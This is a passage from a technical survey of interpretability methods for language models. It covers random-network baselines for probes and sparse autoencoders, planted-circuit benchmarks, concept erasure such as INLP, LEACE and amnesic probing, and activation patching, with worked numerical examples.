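If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few copies there are.

Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 randomised copies on three probing tasks. On the sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might show a significant difference. On parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the randomised copies, though the other layers also contain the information. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech,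 so a probe can get most answers right from a random vector that identifies the word.

In the third task, a probe used Pythia-160m's activations on place names to predict each place's latitude and longitude. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the final layers of the trained model scored significantly higher. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode more about space than its embeddings contain. But part of the gap comes from information lost in the random layers, so a more direct test is whether the trained layers score higher than the embeddings' 0.45.

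Keeping the embeddings is one of several milder kinds of randomisation, each suited to a different claim. Researchers can re-randomise a single block of the network to test a claim about that block, or use a partly trained checkpoint to find out when a signal appeared. They can also apply a random rotation to the activations. This scrambles the individual axes, so it is a good control for claims about single neurons. It is useless as a control for linear probes, which do just as well afterwards because a rotation preserves all the distances between activations. None of these controls requires training another language model, and several take no more compute than one run of the existing one.

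An untrained network is a demanding but imperfect control because it retains so much of the input. If a probe does no better on the trained model than on random copies, its accuracy is no evidence that training created the signal. The model may still use the signal, as with the difference between "key" and "keys". The control can also be too easy to beat when random layers damage information that trained layers merely preserve, as happened with the place names.

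### Four types of failure

Méloux and colleagues sort the errors of interpretability research into four types. The first is estimation error, where a result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing correction for multiple tests, as it did with the salmon. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, no linear classifier for black and white pieces in the Othello network did well. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. They consider this the deepest of the four problems. The fourth is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, as when they report that a property is decodable and conclude that the network computes it.

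The untrained BERT case involves both estimation error and this kind of mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks reveal much of the mismatch. Neither helps much when two explanations fit the trained network equally well and both fit it better than they fit the randomised copies.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

An SAE is trained without labels, which might make it less likely than a probe to find anything in a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version had entirely new weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. Another kept the trained embeddings, and a third was the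 model before its first training step. As a control that ought to fail, they also took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that a repeated word had a different embedding each time.

The features were scored by a common automated method. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it, then uses that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In Pythia-6.9b, features from the randomised models scored about as well as features from the trained one, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, features from the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained versions.

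These scores measure how well a description predicts a feature, and simple features are easy to describe. Any network that distinguishes between words can have a feature for the word "river", and a description of that feature will score well. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one token or a handful. In the trained model, the spread grew with depth, as we would expect if later layers held more abstract features. But the noise control had a wide spread at every depth, so a wide spread alone is not evidence of abstraction.

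A short calculation shows why random weights leave so much for an SAE to find. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is a feature's direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so the activations still have the sparse structure that SAEs look for. The nonlinear steps in transformers may also add to this sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or pure noise through a small random MLP, the output was easier to represent sparsely than the input. They leave open which explanation matters more in full transformers. They claim only that the usual scores often fail to reveal anything extra that SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

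### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature. In the first baseline, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains. In the second, the encoder's directions stay random instead. In the third, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, the decoder's directions can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

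The comparison used four common scores. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Interpretability is how accurately a language model, given a feature's description, predicts which passages activate that feature. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news article. For causal editing, the researcher copies some feature values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

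The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives average scores for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
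| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on causal editing, but it isn't fully random because it still has a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with it. With a fully random decoder, the causal editing score drops to 0.55. Across two language models and two types of SAE, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and 21 of 30 on sparse probing.

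Sparse probing is more worrying, because a decoder of random directions scores only 0.03 lower. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, although the tests do not show that trained SAEs fail to find them.

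### Planted features

An untrained network can expose a method's false alarms but not what it misses. To test for misses, Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation as a weighted sum of an average of 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the right number of features and the right average number of active ones.

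When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows the same number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9%. The task was therefore solvable, and explained variance did not show that the other three had failed. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

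SAEs can also do much better on synthetic tests. Heap and colleagues found that standard SAEs recovered the planted features in their own toy dataset almost perfectly when the penalty for activating many features was neither too weak nor too strong. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while theirs used 32 times as many. Success on planted features thus depends heavily on the ratio of features to dimensions, which nobody knows for a real model.

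It is also unclear whether TopK's advantage carries over to language models, because real activations come with no list of true features to check against. On Gemma's activations, partly random TopK SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple synthetic data. This doesn't quite follow, because the comparison relies on scores that they had shown to be poor guides to feature recovery. TopK also did best on a second synthetic dataset, in which the features were correlated.

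### A microprocessor as a test subject

A method can find the right parts and still mislead researchers about what those parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation tracks each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up sequences of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

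Jonas and Kording removed a chip's transistors one at a time, the equivalent of ablation. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Others were necessary for only some games, because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need during start-up and another does not. It would therefore be misleading to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor".

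The ablation result was correct, since removing that transistor does stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. The error is in the label, which would have been different with a different choice of games. Researchers face the same problem when they ablate an attention head and only one of three test tasks fails. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor could repeat a single operation, so that the behaviour depended on only one kind of computation.

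Their correlational methods misled them in other ways. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five they examined have no direct role in setting it. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, a few of which tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and the chip depends on them, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information.

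### Transformers with a known program

A microprocessor is very different from a transformer, so researchers have built transformers that run known programs. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights with no training. One program calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first MLP writes a 1 into the residual stream wherever the token is "x" and a 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages these numbers over all positions so far. The stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the MLP's result and one holds the answer.

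This tiny model shows how a probe can detect a property accurately but mislead researchers about where the model computes it. Each token in the vocabulary has its own input dimension, so a linear probe can detect "x" perfectly in the embeddings, before the MLP has run. But the attention head reads the MLP's copy. A researcher can verify this in a compiled model by looking at the weights.

Compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that matter for testing. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimension or subspace, so there is no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known programs, to get closer to natural models. Most of the programs came from Tracr, and one was a simplified procedure for the IOI task.

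The training builds on a technique called interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in the program to a component of the transformer. The researcher runs the program on one input, but gives one variable the value it would have on a second input. The researcher then makes the same swap in the assigned component and trains the transformer to match the program's output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

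Gupta and colleagues found that models trained with this method reached an IIA of 100%, but components with no assigned role still affected the output. The program therefore didn't fully describe the computation, even though every tested swap gave the right result. They fixed this by also swapping the unassigned components during training and penalising any change in the output. With more flexible methods, perfect scores are possible even on untrained language models.

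Even then, the right answer depends on the type of intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the unassigned components' outputs with their averages did not change the models' answers, but replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) had an effect. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

They then used 16 of the models to compare automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, was significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable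 from ACDC.

This ranking may not hold for natural models. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right output. Small gradients would handicap methods that depend on them, even if those methods work well elsewhere. The models' weights, however, have a distribution similar to that of natural models. When Gupta and colleagues deleted the components that ACDC had rejected, the change in accuracy was also closer to that of naturally trained models than the change in compiled models was.

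Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum standard because they argue that a method that fails on such small models will not succeed on large ones. However, a method could fail here because of small gradients and still work on a natural model. Success on the benchmark is an even less reliable guide to how a method will perform on a language model. Each benchmark transformer performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Training a model in the ordinary way produces realistic weights, but researchers then cannot be certain which algorithm it has learned.

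## Erasing a property to test whether the model uses it

Researchers can also create a known case with a network trained in the ordinary way, by designing its training task so that one property doesn't help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense doesn't vary in this control dataset, it can't help a model choose an answer.

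The researchers trained small networks on the control dataset and on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed the networks for tense. In one recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy after control training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. The verbs in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set, so it had not just memorised them. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors were random at the start instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above guessing and almost equal.

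Ravichander and colleagues also trained a network to judge whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less information about it, so large networks may encode irrelevant properties partly because they have more capacity than the task requires.

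A model can therefore carry a property that its training never required. Researchers can test whether the model uses the property by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the model performs worse.

### Repeated projection

The best-known erasure method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe for the property and takes its direction w. Every activation h then becomes

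h̃ = (I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²) h = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w,

where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so w·h̃ is zero and the probe gives every input the same score. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction. The researcher therefore trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations, and the researcher measures how its behaviour has changed.

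Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, and the second is positive for the past tense and negative for the present.

| Sentence | Original | After one projection | After two projections | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, past | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Plural, present | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
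| Singular, past | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Singular, present | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

A support vector machine, a linear probe that maximizes the gap between the classes, gives w = (1, 1). The direction (1, 0) would also read number perfectly, but the nearest points would lie only 1 from the boundary, whereas with (1, 1) all four lie 1.41 away. For the plural, present-tense sentence, w·h is 3 − 1 = 2 and ‖w‖² is also 2, so the projection subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (2, −2). Number is still decodable from two of the four points. The next probe's direction is (1, −1), and projecting that out sends all four points to zero.

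The erasure has now removed tense too. If a later layer uses only tense, it will fail, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it was using number.

### Erasure in a single step

The last column of the table shows a gentler method. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. To erase a property linearly, then, it is enough to make the means equal. The smallest change that does so, by average squared distance, is

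r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects the rescaled activations onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Computing this formula doesn't require repeated training.

In the example, plurals have a mean of (2, 0) and singulars a mean of (−2, 0). LEACE maps each point (x, y) to (−y, y), which gives both classes a mean of (0, 0) and leaves tense intact. It moves the points an average squared distance of 4, compared with 5 for setting the first coordinate to zero.

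In real models, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 of 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

A linear score can still detect a property when the class means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers average loss but not rankings. Suppose one class has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and every member of the other class scores 0. Both means are 0, but three of the first class's four scores are above 0, so the AUROC is 0.75.

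### Amnesic probing of BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test whether BERT relies on six linguistic properties when it predicts words. In their first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94% of the time. They then erased each property from the last layer and measured the accuracy again.

The experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, to show how much damage any removal of that size would do. The other gave BERT the erased label back, as an extra vector of 32 numbers, and fine-tuned the word-prediction step to use it. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to account for the damage. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

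| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
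| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT's accuracy fell when a property was erased. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85.1% of the time, but erasing that information did no harm, while erasing dependency labels, which were harder to decode, eliminated nearly all of BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in BERT's accuracy was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase-boundary counterexample is stronger evidence than the correlation.

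Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. The evidence for dependency labels is weak. Erasing them removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random already cut accuracy to 12.3%. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, BERT's accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that it uses the labels. The evidence for coarse part of speech is stronger, since erasing it left accuracy 28 points below the random control.

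*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP, the cruder tool, had therefore misplaced the signal and exaggerated its importance.

Because LEACE removes so little, it can also erase a property at every layer of a model in turn. Doing this for part of speech raised the loss of Meta's LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear method called SAL raised it to 3.24. Both methods target the same information, so much of SAL's effect must be unintended damage. LEACE probably causes some too. It raised the loss of Pythia-6.9b to 3.57 bits, but a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do no worse than the 2.66 bits that come from predicting each token from its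 frequency alone.

### Damage to correlated information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a slanted probe like the one in the two-dimensional example is to be expected. Even when a property's own features classify every example perfectly, a probe that maximises the gap between classes will put weight on a second feature if that feature also separates the classes among the examples nearest the boundary. The first projection then mixes or damages the second feature. Later projections can't repair it, and after enough rounds nothing may be left.

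To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that had no reason to use the property they were about to erase, an approach similar to using a control dataset. In one test, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences, using only data in which the presence of negation words like "never" did not vary. Erasing negation should not have affected this classifier, but INLP reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. In similar tests on two sets of tweets, where the erased property was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60% on tasks with two possible answers. In each case, a researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on the property.

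Removing random directions would not expose this mistake, because they seldom coincide with the feature that the probe has confused with the property. Giving the model the erased label back is a better check. If erasing grammatical number has also destroyed tense, restoring the number label will not restore tense. But this control involves fine-tuning, which may teach the model a new way to do the task. Elazar and colleagues also found that the extra label added three or four points even when nothing had been erased.

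### Information that survives erasure

Erasure can also fail by removing too little. Suppose a network encodes plurals as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singulars as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and no linear probe can beat guessing. But the signs match for plurals and differ for singulars, and an MLP with a few neurons can detect this. The MLPs in a transformer's later layers have thousands of neurons, so they could still distinguish plurals from singulars after erasure.

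BERT recovers erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Those layers must have rebuilt the property from information the projection missed, either a non-linear copy or clues in the surrounding words.

*LEACE* conjectures that no general method can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without damaging other information, unless it relies on detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, the network could store the property in encrypted form.

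### Measuring both failures

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. They tried to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", while preserving that of the noun nearer the verb, "keys". After each intervention, they checked the result with validation probes trained on separate data from the probes that guided the intervention.

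Completeness measures how closely the validation probe's verdict on the target matches the ideal. After erasure of a property with k possible values, the ideal is an equal probability for each, and

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ,

where δ is the distance between the probe's probabilities and equal ones (half the sum of the absolute differences). Selectivity here measures how little the verdict on the other property changes, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly selective, still scores zero.

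These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

RLACE searches for the smallest subspace whose removal prevents a linear probe from detecting the property. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, from singular to plural or the reverse. FGSM changes the activation so that a non-linear probe misclassifies it.

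A validation probe would give a completeness of 0.33 if it still put about 83% of its probability on one grammatical number, singular or plural, after erasure. That score may overstate how much information INLP left behind. Every English noun has a number, so the probe's training data had no examples without one, and its confidence about an activation with number erased may mean little. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of nullifying a property, not any one method. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, takes the same view and applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent, and not to properties like gender, where every case has some value. In Pythia-70m, which seems to mark only plurals, removing the mark makes a noun singular instead of leaving it without number.

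Reversal avoids this difficulty and allows a more precise prediction. AlterRep turned nearly all of BERT's correct verbs into incorrect ones, much as Hao and Linzen's intervention did. Canby and colleagues therefore argue that doubts like Kumar's apply mainly to erasure, not to every probe-guided intervention. Reversal is still imperfect, since AlterRep also disturbed the number of the other noun, and no method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70m, where its method, HDMI, reached perfect completeness.

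### What an erasure result permits

If erasing a property harms the model's performance and removing random directions doesn't, the later computation depends on something at that site that is linearly related to the property. This doesn't establish that the model uses the property itself, and the kind of error it makes is better evidence for that than the size of the drop. With the target word hidden, erasing coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, while removing random directions left it at 84%. On nouns, erasure cut accuracy only from 43% to 34%. Of 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb for 3,982 after the erasure, compared with 200 before. These are the errors we would expect if the model had lost track of which part of speech belongs in the gap.

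Ravichander and colleagues hold that if erasing a property does not harm a model's performance on a task, the model does not need that property for the task. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may still use it, because a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour. Both can be right, since a model can use information that it could do without. Other components may also compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair.

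Even the weaker conclusion needs evidence that the erasure worked, preferably from both linear and non-linear probes. It also applies only to the place where the researcher intervened. For example, erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made no difference to accuracy, but erasing them from the middle layers reduced accuracy when the target word was hidden, though only slightly for phrase starts.

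### Decodable information that a model does not express

An erasure test also needs a behaviour that can get worse. *Decodable but Not Actionable*, an audit by Liang, Cheng and Wajid (August 2026), describes models that perform badly even though the relevant property can be decoded well from them. Eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, received text descriptions of engineering sketches that listed shapes and their measurements. The models had to name the relation between two shapes from eight options, such as "parallel", "tangent" or no constraint.

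Answers were scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights all eight options equally, so guessing gives about 0.125. Linear probes on the pretrained models' activations scored 0.68–0.72, and shuffling the labels removed most of that score. Probes on randomly initialised copies scored 0.48–0.55, so pretraining had made the relations easier to read linearly. However, a set of decision trees reached 0.70 on the raw measurements alone.

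When asked to name the relation, the models scored only 0.03–0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's bias toward certain answers raised the range to 0.14–0.38, still far below the probes' scores.

Liang and colleagues then intervened in three of the models. They corrupted the embeddings of one shape with noise and restored its clean activation at layer 4, a form of activation patching. Where the noise had changed the probe's prediction, this brought back the original prediction in 75–84% of cases. This result, which the audit treats as causal influence, shows an effect on the probe but not whether the model uses the relation to answer. They tested the model's own answers by steering activations from "no constraint" towards "parallel". This produced the intended answer at most 7.0% of the time at the strongest setting, compared with up to 8.2%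 for random directions.

Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs closed most of the gap. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and raised the three models' scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. Probes on the frozen models, trained on the same 400 pairs, scored 0.61–0.63, and decision trees scored at most 0.48. The fine-tuned models may have learned to report relations they already encoded, or to compute them better. Liang and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

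The audit includes no erasure test. Erasing the relations from the original models would reveal little, because six of the eight already answer near or below chance. The fine-tuned models would be better to test, because if they learned to report relations that the original models already represented, erasing the directions that the original probes found should sharply reduce their accuracy.

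## Copying activations from one input to another

Activation patching gives a property a different value, rather than erasing it, by copying in an activation from the model's run on another input. If that activation carries the property, the output should change to match the new value.

### One patch, step by step

Take the IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", whose answer is "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary does the giving ("Mary gave a drink to"), so the answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

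1. Run the model on the clean sentence and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but replace that component's activation with the saved one. Everything after it recomputes.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A token's logit is the raw score from which the model computes its probability, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", then

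recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose LD is 3.5 on the clean sentence, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John", and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If patching a head raises LD to −1.4, recovery is 2.1/7, or 0.3. The model still prefers "John", but the patch has moved LD 30% of the way to its clean value. Repeating this for every head shows which heads matter to the result.

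Such a map covers only what differs between the two inputs, so it misses components that do the same thing in both runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language.

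### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The patch above copies clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The two tests can identify different components.

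Suppose components A and B affect the output only through a third component, C. In an AND circuit, C gives the right answer only if A and B both have clean values. Restoring just one of them in a corrupted run doesn't repair the answer, so denoising finds only C. Noising finds all three components, because corrupting any of them breaks the answer. In an OR circuit, C needs only one clean value. Restoring either A or B repairs the answer, so denoising finds all three components. Corrupting just one of the two does no harm, so noising finds only C.

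Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's saved value already reflects the clean versions of everything before it, so restoring that value is enough to recover "Prize". A successful denoising patch late in a network is therefore weak evidence about where the model computed the information.

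GPT-2 Small has something like an OR circuit for the IOI task. Its Name Mover heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and when researchers ablate one of them, backup heads do part of the copying instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of this self-repair in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablation would make a head look about 30% as important as it is.

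### The choice of corruption and metric

The corrupted IOI sentence above changes both the correct name and its position, since "Mary" comes first and "John" second. In "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", the correct name is also "John", but it comes first, as "Mary" did in the clean sentence. Patching between this sentence and the clean one therefore cannot reveal a head that carries only the position of the correct name.

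Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, as in causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words, for example swapping "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effects of MLP layers around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with word replacement, where it was barely noticeable. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave sharper results than noise.

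On the IOI task, noise made one attention head in the first layer appear to harm performance, although earlier work had found that this head helps by signalling that a name is repeated. The head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under the noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur on ordinary text, and they recommend word replacement. But neither method recovered the known circuit. When effects were measured by logit difference, each method detected only one of the three main Name Movers.

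The results also depend on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the top answer. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because a corrupted run already gives that answer a low probability, which can't fall much further. When inputs were corrupted by replacing words, measuring probability detected one of two such heads in the IOI circuit, while measuring the logit difference detected both.

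Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but a patch can improve it just by damaging the model. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model so that it gave both names the same logit would raise the logit difference from −3.5 to 0, a recovery of 0.5. They therefore advise checking the logit of each answer separately.

### Whether an effect carries over

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally cannot test whether a component's contribution depends on what earlier components do. For example, if patching head B moves the logit difference by 0.5, B's contribution could still be different if the earlier heads behaved differently.

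Suppose that head A's output a and head B's output b are both 0 on the clean input, and that B normally copies A. One hypothesis is that the final output is y = b, and another is that y = b + a(b − a). If a researcher patches A alone, B copies the new value, so b − a is 0 and the hypotheses agree. If the researcher patches B alone, a stays at 0, so they agree again. They differ only when the researcher sets both. With a = 1 and b = 2, the first gives y = 2 and the second gives y = 3.

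The problem grows with the number of components. If two components have a straight-line relationship, as here, and the hypotheses are polynomials of degree three or less, each hypothesis has ten coefficients. Single patches supply only seven independent constraints, which leaves 30% of the dimensions untested. With five components, single patches supply 16 constraints on 56 coefficients, which leaves 71.4% of the dimensions untested.

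The test that Kadu and colleagues propose measures B's effect once with A at its clean value a₀ and once with A at a changed value a₁:

[y(a₁, b₁) − y(a₁, b₀)] − [y(a₀, b₁) − y(a₀, b₀)].

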